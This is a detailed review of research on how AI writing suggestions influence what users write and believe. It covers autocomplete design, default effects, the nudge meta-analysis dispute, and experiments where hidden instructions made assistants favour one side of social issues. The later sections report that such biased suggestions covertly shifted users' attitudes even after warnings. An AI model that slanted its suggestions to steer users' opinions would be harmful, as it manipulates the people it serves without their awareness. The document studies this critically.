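# How the length, number, timing and placement of AI suggestions affect their influence on users

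## What a suggestion is and how its influence is measured

An AI suggestion is text or advice that an assistant offers and that the user may accept, edit or ignore. Phone keyboards suggest the next word, email programs finish sentences, code editors fill in whole functions, and chat assistants draft letters. The designers of early text prediction mainly wanted to save keystrokes. They kept suggestions to a few words because, according to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), reading a longer one could take more time than typing the words. Language models have since made long, fluent suggestions easy to produce, and researchers in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) now also ask whether suggestions change what people say and believe. The answer depends partly on how long the suggestions are, how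 many appear at once, and when and where they appear.

### From the text so far to grey words on the screen

Gmail's Smart Compose, which finishes sentences as people write emails, is a well-documented example of autocomplete. It uses a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words before it. According to *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), the email program sends the text typed so far to a server with each keystroke. The model also uses the subject line, the previous email in the thread, the date and time, and the user's region. A procedure called beam search then builds phrases by extending the most promising openings with their most likely next words, keeping only the best few results, and repeating until a phrase reaches the end of a sentence or a maximum length.

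Each finished candidate has a confidence score, which is the logarithm of its probability adjusted for its length. In the simplest version, for a candidate of *n* words *w*₁ … *w*ₙ that follows a context *c*:

score = (1/*n*) × [log P(*w*₁ | *c*) + log P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) + … + log P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)]

Each extra word multiplies a phrase's probability by a number below one, so without the adjustment, long candidates would nearly always score lower than short ones. Smart Compose shows only the top candidate, and only if its score passes a threshold. Google sets that threshold according to how often it wants suggestions to appear, so their frequency depends on the company's choice as well as on the model.

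An inline suggestion is text that appears at the cursor, usually in grey, inside the user's own writing. The user can press a key to insert it, insert it and then edit it, or keep typing, in which case it disappears and the cycle starts again.

Later assistants keep this cycle but change its components. Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3, a much larger model, and drew each next word at random from the likely ones, which makes the suggestions more varied. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) used GPT-4o, with a written instruction to keep suggestions to ten words or fewer. Designers can now set length with such an instruction, whereas it used to depend on how far ahead a weak model could usefully predict.

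The length of a suggestion that people read can also differ from the length they accept. Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code* describes a programming assistant that sometimes shows the rest of a line and sometimes a whole block of code. Microsoft's Visual Studio editor lets programmers accept such a suggestion one word or one line at a time (Microsoft, 2025).

### Length, number, timing and placement

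Length is the easiest of the four design variables to picture. If a user writing a restaurant review has typed "My sister and I tried the new Thai place on Friday. The food …", an assistant could suggest a continuation at any of four lengths.

| Length | Continuation | What it brings into the review |
|---|---|---|
| Word | was | Almost nothing |
| Phrase | was worth the wait | A favourable verdict, and the claim that there was a wait |
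| Sentence | was worth the wait, though the portions were small for what they charge. | Price as a standard of judgment, and a "good, but" structure |
| Paragraph | was worth the wait, though the portions were small for what they charge. Our waiter forgot the drinks and never apologised. With so many cheaper places on the same street, it is hard to see a reason to go back. | Service as a topic, a comparison with the neighbours, and a conclusion that overturns the opening verdict |

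The right-hand column lists framing, which is a text's choice of topics, slant and wording. The writer will presumably delete the mention of forgotten drinks if the waiter did bring them. It is harder to predict whether the review will still discuss service after that.

Length limits how much framing a suggestion can carry, but it does not determine how much it does carry. The single word "disappointed" would have settled the verdict. An ordinary phrase can do the same. *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases* (2017) gives "I love this place" as a reasonable prediction for the start of a restaurant review, and a writer who accepts those four words has committed to a rave review.

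Google tested Smart Compose models on emails that people had already written. In one comparison, the largest model's one-word predictions matched what the person had written 85% of the time, and its five-word predictions matched 44% of the time. So there is a fair chance that a user who accepts a five-word suggestion was about to write something else, and that chance is presumably higher for longer suggestions.

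Number means how many alternative suggestions appear at once. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) compared showing none, one, three and six. Placement means where suggestions appear, such as inline, in a pop-up list at the cursor, in a bar above a phone keyboard, or in a side panel next to the text. Number and placement tend to vary together in practice. *Choice Over Control* (2023) notes that interfaces can show a single suggestion inline but usually show several in a pop-up list of about three to six.

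The timing of a suggestion can mean several things. One is the delay between the last keystroke and the suggestion. The list in Buschek and colleagues' editor appeared after a quarter of a second, while the suggestion in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment took about 1.5 seconds, half of which was deliberate waiting. Timing can also mean the display trigger, the event that makes a suggestion appear. A pause in typing is one trigger. Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026), in *AToM CoWriter*, list systems that respond to every input and others that wait for a certain amount of editing, and many tools also let users request a suggestion with a key press. The trigger affects the numbers that studies report, since someone who asks for a suggestion already wants help. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (2023), people accepted more than half of the suggestions they had asked for, but as few as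 35% of those that appeared unasked.

Timing can also mean the stage of the task. Much of this research borrows a 1981 model by Linda Flower and John Hayes, who divided writing into planning, translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing, stages that writers move back and forth between. The stage at which help feels intrusive depends on the writer. Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, reviewed 109 papers and interviewed 15 writers. Writers who cared most about content, such as academics, wanted ownership of the planning, while creative writers cared more about control over wording and revision.

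Timing can also mean whether a suggestion appears before or after the user has formed a judgment. A diner writing a review may have settled on three stars before seeing any suggestion, or may still be deciding. The length of a pause is weak evidence of which is true, because a writer who stops for two seconds may have made up their mind and be looking for a word, or may have no opinion yet.

Length, number, timing and placement are a small part of what could matter. *A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (2024), which draws on 115 papers, sorts the features of writing assistants under task, user, technology, interaction and ecosystem. The same suggested sentence may influence someone writing a birthday greeting differently from someone writing a political post.

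### What counts as influence

Companies and researchers most often report the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users insert. GitHub, which makes the Copilot programming assistant, shows this rate to business customers and tells them that a rise suggests trust and usefulness. The rate is simple to log, but people can easily misread it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that a heavy focus on acceptance could favour "a high volume of simple and short suggestions". GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep.

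A second measure is the share of the finished text that came from the AI, which can be quite different from the acceptance rate in the same sessions. In a preliminary study by Buschek and colleagues, 30 people writing emails triggered 3,042 lists of suggestions and accepted 455 suggestions, or about 15 per 100 lists. Yet suggestions supplied about 30% of the words in the average email (14.5 of 49). The acceptance rate would be far below 15% if every phrase in every list were counted as a separate suggestion.

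Neither figure shows what the writer argued, so researchers also look at topics and slant. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an opinionated assistant, which the experimenters had set up to favour one side. Paid raters who had not written the posts then marked whether the writer of each sentence was arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When several raters judged the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues later used language models to sort text from the same experiment into twenty topics, such as addiction or global connectivity.

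People can write things they do not believe, so attitude shift, a change in the user's own opinion, needs its own measure. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed participants after the writing task and compared their answers with those of a randomly assigned group that had written without an assistant. They did not open the survey with the central question, to reduce the risk that participants would give the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

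Perceived ownership is how much users feel that the finished text is their own, and it is also measured by questionnaire. It can be lower when acceptance is higher, so a product team that tracks only the acceptance rate might mistake such a result for a success. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people whose assistant drew on passages they had highlighted while reading accepted more of its output than a comparison group, but rated their ownership of the result lower (3.7 against 4.8).

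More seriously, the acceptance rate can understate uptake, the appearance of a suggestion's framing in what the user writes or decides. Suppose the restaurant reviewer sees "though the portions were small for what they charge", ignores it, and types "not cheap, mind you". The log records a rejection, even though the review now mentions price, as the suggestion did.

Bhat and colleagues found signs of this at scale. Each suggestion that a participant saw on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on that topic in the final post and, in a separate calculation, about 2 more words that the participant had typed unaided. If these figures are taken at face value, counting only accepted text would miss more than two fifths of the association. But part of the association may reflect the writer's influence on the suggestions, because the model continues what the writer has begun. Someone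 who starts writing about loneliness will receive suggestions about loneliness.

An answer can resemble an AI suggestion because both are about the same subject, so studies of influence need a comparison with people who saw no suggestion. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) had 47 people write about an O. Henry short story, with an AI suggestion on the screen for some tasks and not for others. They compared every answer with the AI text, including answers from people who had not seen it. One measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. On an analytical question, answers scored 0.104 from people who had not seen the AI text and 0.128 from people who had. Most of the overlap therefore came from writing about the same story, and without the comparison it would have looked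 like influence. A measure of matching sentiment was about twice as high for people who had seen the AI text (0.147, compared with 0.070). The sample was small and Welzel and Vincent call their tests exploratory, but the method is sound and more studies should use it.

Three ideas from psychology recur in explanations of such effects. Anchoring is the influence of the first information a person sees on their later judgments. Self-persuasion happens when people are persuaded by arguments they wrote themselves. A default is the outcome that follows if a person does nothing.

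### Why it matters to change one thing at a time

Many experiments in this field compare two complete interfaces, so they can show which interface had the larger effect but not which feature caused it. *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* (2022), for example, compared two ways of writing on a phone. In one, the user picked from three phrases of eight to twelve words. In the other, the AI kept writing, word by word, until the user stopped it. If people end up with more AI text in the second interface, the cause could be the greater length, the lack of alternatives, or the fact that users must act to stop the text rather than to get it.

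Changing two features at once makes it hard to tell which one had an effect, and the two effects can also cancel out. Suppose long suggestions raise the AI's share of a text by ten percentage points, and offering three alternatives instead of one lowers it by ten. A study that compares three long suggestions with one short one would find no difference, and readers might conclude that neither length nor number matters. Testing all four combinations (one short, three short, one long and three long) separates the two effects and also shows whether length matters more when only one suggestion is offered.

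Welzel and Vincent also varied the task and the form of the suggestion together. Their analytical task came with a fully written answer and their creative task with a bullet-point outline, and the written answer left stronger traces. This is equally consistent with finished prose having more influence than an outline and with people relying on AI more for analysis than for fiction. They acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations with their data.

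*On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, 2016) used a cleaner design. It compared two versions of a phone keyboard that offered identical words on identical buttons. In both, tapping a button repeatedly inserted the same phrase. The versions differed only in whether the user could see a preview of the coming words, so any difference between the reviews people wrote with them must come from that preview.

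Even careful experiments from different years are hard to compare, partly because they use different models. Arnold and colleagues' keyboard used counts of short word sequences in about 214,000 restaurant reviews. Buschek and colleagues used GPT-2, Jakesch and colleagues used GPT-3, and the 2026 study with the ten-word limit used GPT-4o, which is already an old model. More people will probably accept a better model's suggestions, whatever their length, so a higher acceptance rate in a newer study is weak evidence about the interface.

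## Default effects, and whether a text suggestion is a default

Some writers describe the suggestions they get from an assistant as a default. If they are right, about thirty years of research on defaults applies to AI writing tools. Most of that research is about choices such as joining a pension plan or an organ donor register, where an employer or a government has to decide what happens to people who do nothing.

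### Pensions and organ donors

*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared employees hired before and after the introduction of automatic enrolment in a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan in which employees invest part of their pay. The earlier group had to sign up, while the later group were in the plan unless they opted out. The later group were 50% more likely to take part, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019).

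Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. People hired at different times may differ in other ways, but those differences probably do not explain why so many had the same rate and fund. Madrian and Shea attribute the result partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice.

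The best-known study of defaults, published by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein in 2003, is about organ donation. In an online experiment, 161 people imagined that they had just moved to a new state. Of those told that residents were not donors unless they signed up (opt-in), 42% agreed to be donors. The share was 82% among those told that residents were donors unless they declined (opt-out), and 79% among those who had to choose without a default. Changing the default took one mouse click, so physical effort explains little of the gap.

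The group without a default is important for AI suggestions because studies of them usually compare a suggestion with no suggestion, whereas research on defaults usually compares opt-in with opt-out. Making donation the default raised agreement by only three percentage points over a free choice, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all of the difference between opt-in and opt-out came from the opt-in version, which lowered agreement. This pattern may be specific to questions on which most people already lean one way. Still, it would not be surprising if AI studies found smaller effects than research on defaults.

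Johnson and Goldstein also compared recorded consent across European countries. It ranged from about 4% to 28% in four countries with opt-in systems, and from 86% to nearly 100% in seven with opt-out systems. The opt-out figures are easy to misread because they include everyone who has not objected, even people who have never thought about it. Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, praises the research but says the popular author Dan Ariely presented the chart of these rates in a misleading way.

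Actual donation rates differ far less than consent rates between opt-in and opt-out systems. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 14.1 donors per million people under opt-in and 16.4 under opt-out, a rise of about 16%. Another analysis, which included more of Eastern Europe, put the rise at 56%. Consent may not lead to a donation because families can object, doctors may hesitate to rely on presumed consent, and an organ may not match anyone waiting. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is one factor among many and recommends investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs. Similarly, the rate at which users accept AI text should not be read as a measure of how often their opinions change.

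### Three explanations

Researchers usually explain default effects in three ways, which can operate together.

Keeping a default saves effort. People have no form to fill in, and they need only decide whether the default is good enough instead of comparing every option. Governments can also make opting out harder. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

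People may also take a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, as some of the employees Madrian and Shea studied apparently did. If this explains default effects, they should be weaker when people distrust the person or organisation behind the default, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study that found this.

Finally, a default can shift the reference point from which people judge their options. If they regard the default as something they already have, switching means giving it up, and people tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. A label alone may be enough to produce this effect. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues describe, arbitrarily calling a policy the "status quo" made it more attractive.

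### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets from 35 articles, with 73,675 participants in all. Every study compared opt-in with opt-out. To put different outcomes on one scale, they used Cohen's *d*, which for an amount such as money donated is

*d* = (average under opt-out − average under opt-in) / standard deviation

For yes-or-no choices they converted the two proportions *p* with an arcsine formula, which in its usual form is

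*d* = 2 arcsin √*p*(opt-out) − 2 arcsin √*p*(opt-in)

For the organ donation experiment, this gives about 0.86 when opt-out (82%) is compared with opt-in (42%), but only about 0.08 when opt-out is compared with a free choice (79%).

The pooled effect was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In studies of yes-or-no choices, the average difference was 27 percentage points. Individual results varied widely. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significantly negative, meaning fewer people chose the option when it was the default.

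Jachimowicz and colleagues then looked for moderators, features of a study that are associated with larger or smaller effects. Defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases and smaller ones on environmental choices, possibly because people hold environmental preferences more strongly. If so, a suggestion should have more influence on a writer who has no firm view.

Two trained coders also rated how much each of the three explanations was likely to apply to each study, given its design. Effects were larger where the default looked like a recommendation or like the status quo, by about 0.3 in each case. Effect size was unrelated to the ratings for saved effort. This is only weak evidence that effort does not matter, because few of the studies varied the effort of switching, and the coders worked from descriptions, not from measurements of what participants thought. The moderators left most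 of the variation in effect size unexplained.

### The dispute over publication bias

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. Researchers disagree sharply about whether nudges work on average. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 440 effects from over 200 studies and found an average *d* of 0.45, which a later correction to the data reduced to 0.43. Defaults had a larger average effect, 0.62 before the correction.

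Small studies in this collection tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals publish small studies only if the results are impressive. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged this problem and judged it moderate, but Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) judged it severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. When they averaged over many statistical models of how publication might have filtered the results, giving more weight to the models that fitted the data better, the average effect fell to 0.04.

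The title of Maier and colleagues' paper makes the result sound worse for defaults than it is. They estimated the effect of defaults only as part of a broader group of "structure" nudges, which also includes changes to the effort, range or consequences of options. The average effect for that group was 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43, and the data fitted an effect and no effect about equally well. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.23 and the data favoured an effect by about three to one. For nudges that only provide information, the evidence was strongly against any average effect.

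A second critical letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022), makes an exception for defaults. This adds little support for default effects, because the letter cites the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for the exception and offers no new evidence. Goldstein is also an author of the letter, and Johnson is an author of the meta-analysis.

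Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, object to averaging such different interventions. In the study with the largest food effect in the collection, a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and people ate more of it. They consider it obvious that some defaults have large effects, and suggest that publication bias could even make the average effect look too small, since researchers may not bother to test or publish what everybody expects. Jachimowicz and colleagues found a hint of this in a standard check of their data, which suggested that eight studies were missing and that including them would raise the average to 0.80, although such checks are unreliable when results vary this much.

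Maier and colleagues replied in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles that publication bias also distorts estimates of how much effects vary, so a few extreme studies cannot settle that question. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) has since questioned an assumption behind the near-zero average. The models treat true effects as following a symmetrical bell curve, so an average near zero implies that about as many nudges backfire as work. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive, which the models explain by inferring a large number of unpublished negative results. The data alone cannot distinguish this explanation from another, in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and not many backfire.

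The dispute continues. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which the average nudge effect was 0.27, but fell to roughly zero after a correction for small studies. The group that contains defaults had the highest average, 0.40, but the difference between it and information nudges was not statistically reliable. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in field trials published in academic journals and by 1.4 points in 126 trials by government nudge units, but that comparison left out defaults, so it does little to settle the dispute.

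There is therefore good evidence that defaults can have large effects, but the average size is uncertain. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates an average effect of 0.58 for defaults from 14 results, with an interval from 0.17 to 1.00. This is close to the estimates of Mertens and Jachimowicz, but the three analyses probably share some studies. This literature does not justify expecting an effect of 0.6 or 0.7 from an AI suggestion, even if the suggestion were a default.

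### What happens if the writer types on

Strictly, a default is what happens if a person does nothing, which excludes some things that people call defaults. For example, a clinic may book patients into flu vaccination slots without asking them. The appointment may well help, by saving a phone call or serving as a reminder, but a patient who does nothing still goes unvaccinated.

In a writing tool, the equivalent of doing nothing is to keep typing and ignore the suggestion. The result depends on the interface.

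| Form | If the writer types on | To get the other outcome | Is it a default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrect | The replacement word stays in the text | Notice the change and undo it | Yes |
| List with the first item pre-selected | Usually nothing enters the text | Press a key to insert the first item, or move to another and insert that | Only among the items in the list |
| Grey inline text | The suggestion disappears | Press a key to insert it | No |

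Autocorrect meets the strict definition of a default. If a phone changes an unusual surname into a common word, the common word goes into the message unless the sender intervenes. All three explanations can apply, since undoing the change takes effort, a "correction" implies that the original was wrong, and the new word is already part of the text. The sender may also never notice the change, and so make no decision about it. The phone interface described in the previous section, in which the AI kept writing until the user stopped it, is also a default, and it can supply far more than a word.

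When a list of suggestions has its first item pre-selected, the writer chooses whether to use a suggestion and, if so, which one. The default for the first choice is usually to use none. In the second, the highlighted item has an advantage because a single key inserts it, while the others need extra key presses. But if the writer would press that key anyway, inserting the highlighted item can become the default. For example, where Enter both starts a new line and accepts the highlighted word, someone who only wanted a new line can insert the word by accident.

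Grey inline text is closer to the opposite of a default. As in an opt-in organ donation scheme, the writer has to opt in to the AI's words, and the default is whatever they type. Inertia, which Madrian and Shea thought kept employees in the pension plan, should make writers less likely to accept the suggestion. Time pressure might have the same effect, because a hurried writer who falls back on the default would ignore the suggestion. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) found that defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial one or none when they had longer.

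### Which explanations still apply to grey text

Text suggestions also save effort, but not in the way a pension default does. The pension default spares people from having to act at all, while accepting grey text replaces many key presses with one. Longer suggestions save more typing but take longer to read. The thinking saved may matter more than the typing. A writer who was wondering how to describe a restaurant can instead ask whether "was worth the wait" will do, which is easier to answer and may settle the verdict of the review.

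Of the three, the implied recommendation seems the most likely to apply fully to text suggestions, because it requires only that the writer sees the text and draws a conclusion from it. The writer might conclude that people normally write this here, or that a capable system considers it a good sentence. Either conclusion could be wrong. Smart Compose, for instance, picks suggestions by their probability, which is not the same as recommending them. As with defaults, the influence should also depend on what writers think of the source, and many may not think of an email program as having an opinion they could distrust.

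A shifted reference point is the weakest explanation for why a text suggestion might act as a default, at least at first. A writer does not own a sentence that appeared a second ago and will vanish at the next keystroke, so they lose little by ignoring it. They could still judge their own next attempt against it, but that is closer to anchoring than to loss aversion.

Once the writer presses the key to accept a suggestion, it becomes ordinary text in the draft and stays there unless someone deletes it. Deleting it takes effort and may feel like giving up finished work. Grey text that was not a default when it appeared can therefore become one during revision. This matters most for long suggestions, since a writer may accept a paragraph for the sake of one good sentence and leave the rest in place.

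An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same sentence to one group as grey text and to another as text already in the draft. Inertia and loss aversion should make people more likely to use the sentence mainly in the second group, while an implied recommendation could do so in both.

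## Opinionated autocomplete and writers' attitudes

Grey inline text can change what people write and, to a smaller degree, what they say they believe afterwards, even though it is not a default. Much of the evidence for the effect on stated beliefs comes from two papers, published in 2023 and 2026, that tested opinionated assistants and share four authors.

### Posts about social media

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person read a mock Reddit discussion and wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided, 508 had a GPT-3 assistant whose suggestions presented social media as good, and 491 had one whose suggestions presented it as bad.

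Each suggestion appeared after participants stopped typing for about 1.5 seconds. It came letter by letter, with random delays, to look as though a co-writer were typing, and grew to at least two sentences. Participants inserted it one word at a time, so they could use only the start of a sentence. They could also ask for a different suggestion.

The researchers used two hidden instructions to keep the assistant on one side. The first came at the start. They added the second just before the participant's latest sentence because GPT-3 still tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the opposite view. Raters judged that, with both instructions, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% when it finished a sentence that the participant had started.

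Five hundred independent judges rated the posts. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were reported to be 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These ratios come from a logistic regression, which normally gives a ratio of odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not). If so, favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, not to 57%. The smaller rise also fits the average scores better. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

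Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but does not explain all of it. Paid participants want to finish, and accepting text is quick. Those who wrote for less than 160 seconds differed from the control group by 0.38, compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. This comparison does not isolate convenience, since accepting a lot of text also shortens writing time. But few participants left all the writing to the assistant. They wrote 63% of their sentences without any accepted text and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

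The assistants had less effect on writers' attitudes than on their posts. In the survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the full range of answers, the favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19, less than half the effect on the posts. Much of the slant in the posts therefore probably did not reflect a change of mind.

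Few participants complained of bias. Among those who shared the assistant's view, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those whose view it contradicted. Participants were also more likely to say that the assistant had changed or inspired their argument when it agreed with them (34%) than when it did not (about 20%).

Two features of the survey make these figures hard to interpret. The question did not let participants say that a suggestion was reasonable but unbalanced. The researchers also waited until the end of the study to ask what participants had thought before writing, so that they would not feel committed to a position while they wrote. By then, the assistant had shifted these recollections by 14% of a standard deviation. Some people whom the assistant persuaded may therefore be recorded as having already agreed with it.

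Results from one topic may not generalize, especially since the researchers chose this one because few people have entrenched views on it. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that the team repeated the experiment on a second topic and got the same result.

### Standardised tests, fracking and the death penalty

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including four who wrote the earlier paper, published *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* in Science Advances. Dolan (2026), who interviewed Williams-Ceci, wrote the fullest news account, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

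In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw inline suggestions from GPT-3.5 that were about 24 words long and always favoured testing, and could insert them with the tab key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing and had no autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that included questions on unrelated topics to help hide the study's purpose.

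People with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group, on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"). The average would differ by about this much if half of them had each moved one step, for example from 3 ("not sure") to 4. The effect seems larger than the one in 2023, though the comparison depends on how widely the answers were spread. If their standard deviation was 1.25 points, which is plausible for a five-point scale, the shift would be about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the 2023 effect. The two studies also differed in topic and model.

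In the second experiment, the researchers dealt with the main weakness of the 2023 design by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, rather than relying on their memory afterwards. Each participant wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions supported a liberal or a conservative position, depending on the topic. Participants with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the position in the suggestions. Dolan reports no such movement in the control group, so writing an essay does not by itself explain the change.

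Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example of how much a 20-word suggestion can contain. A participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that it should be, because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion gave the writer a position, a reason and a constitutional authority. Someone who wanted to defend the death penalty would have to delete or ignore all three, and might feel obliged to answer the constitutional point.

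About three-quarters of the participants who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. As in 2023, that wording doesn't show how many thought the suggestions were even-handed and how many just found them sensible.

### The same arguments as a list

Reading the AI's arguments in a list changed people's minds less than writing with the autocomplete did, which suggests that the arguments alone don't explain the autocomplete's effect. Dolan takes this as evidence that writing alongside an AI is a distinct form of influence. It probably is, but the list differed from the autocomplete in several ways at once.

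| | List | Autocomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before writing began | During writing |
| Placement | Apart from the writer's sentences | At the cursor |
| Repetition | One presentation | New suggestions throughout the task |
| Interactivity | Nothing to accept | Text to accept or ignore |
| Fit | The same arguments whatever the person wrote | A continuation of the person's own text |

Placement, timing or relevance could explain the difference. A person can skim a list to get to the task, whereas grey text keeps appearing where they are already looking. Participants also saw the list longer before the survey than they saw the autocomplete suggestions. And autocomplete would give someone writing about university admissions a suggestion about admissions, while a list might not mention the subject until its fourth line, if at all.

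If participants read the list properly, the comparison therefore shows that the arguments alone do not account for the full effect of autocomplete. It does not show whether the rest of the effect comes from accepting text, seeing it at the cursor or something else. Researchers could investigate this by changing one row of the table at a time. Leaving the list on the screen while people write would remove most of the difference in timing. Showing the usual grey text but disabling the tab key would prevent people from accepting it while keeping its position and wording the same.

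### The people who accepted nothing

About 30% of the participants with autocomplete in the 2026 paper's first experiment accepted no suggested text. Dolan and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* both report that attitudes shifted even among these participants. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" them, so exposure alone may be enough to shift attitudes.

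A shift "among" the 30% who accepted nothing is a different result from a shift in a group "including" them. The whole group could average half a point even if those 30% had not moved at all, as long as the other 70% had moved by about 0.7. Only a separate result for the people who accepted nothing would be evidence of whether exposure is enough to shift attitudes.

Even that result would not settle the question, because the researchers randomly assigned who had the assistant, but participants chose whether to accept its suggestions. Those who accepted none may write more fluently, care more about the topic, or dislike AI. The researchers cannot compare them with similar people in the control group, because no one knows which of its members would have refused the suggestions.

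The most obvious form of self-selection would hide an effect. In 2023, participants who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true of standardised testing, the people who accepted nothing would have included more opponents of testing than the control group did, and without any influence from the AI, their average answer should have been further from its position. A shift towards that position in this group is therefore stronger evidence of influence than it would be if supporters had been the ones to refuse. Other kinds of self-selection could exaggerate the effect, though, because people who already had strong arguments for testing would also have had little use for the AI's.

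Bhat and colleagues' reanalysis of the session logs also indicates that ignored suggestions may influence what people write. Randomly assigning some participants to see suggestions that they cannot insert would give a better estimate of the effect of exposure.

### Why the warnings did not help

Most participants in the first experiment had not recognised the bias, so the researchers expected that telling people about it would protect them. Similar messages have had some success against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and debriefed others right after it. Neither message reduced the shift, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team was "very surprised" that the advance warning failed.

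Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, a post on a design blog, quotes the researchers comparing the messages to the brief notices in products such as ChatGPT, which tell users that the AI can make mistakes. Such a notice does not identify a wrong claim or show which side the omissions favour, so a participant who reads it and then finds each suggestion sensible has nothing in particular to correct. The result is a good reason to doubt that a brief, general notice protects anyone. It is weaker evidence that a specific message, such as "this assistant will give you only arguments against fracking", would also fail.

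According to the same passage, the messages "failed to significantly reduce" the shift, so they may still have reduced it slightly. The experiment had at least four groups: no assistant, an assistant alone, an assistant with a warning and an assistant with a debriefing. If the groups were equal in size, each had at most about 275 people. That is enough to detect a warning's effect if it removed most of the shift, but a reduction of a fifth could easily go unnoticed.

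Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, compares this failure with a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass. The experimenters repeatedly told some participants in a guessing game that the computer's praise had nothing to do with their performance. These participants still felt better about themselves and rated their performance higher than those who received neutral feedback. Praise differs from political argument, but in both experiments people knew something was wrong with the source and reacted to it anyway.

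Requarth also suggests a reason, which is that rejecting a bad suggestion and noticing that one's sense of the problem has changed are separate skills. A writer who meant to discuss whether the death penalty deters murder can delete the sentence about the Eighth Amendment and still spend the rest of the essay on whether the penalty is constitutional.

Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared while people were writing, next to the biased suggestion. Mor Naaman, the senior researcher on both papers, told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. Neither paper tested these ideas.

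### Competing explanations for the change in attitude

Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations for how writing with the assistant changed people's attitudes, and said that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between them.

The first is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and beliefs conflict. Someone who has just written, with the AI's help, that fracking should be banned may adjust their survey answer to match the essay. Williams-Ceci describes this adjustment as conscious. If so, the survey answers could reflect a wish to look consistent more than a new belief. The survey's unrelated questions make the study's purpose harder to guess, but people can still remember what they wrote a few minutes earlier.

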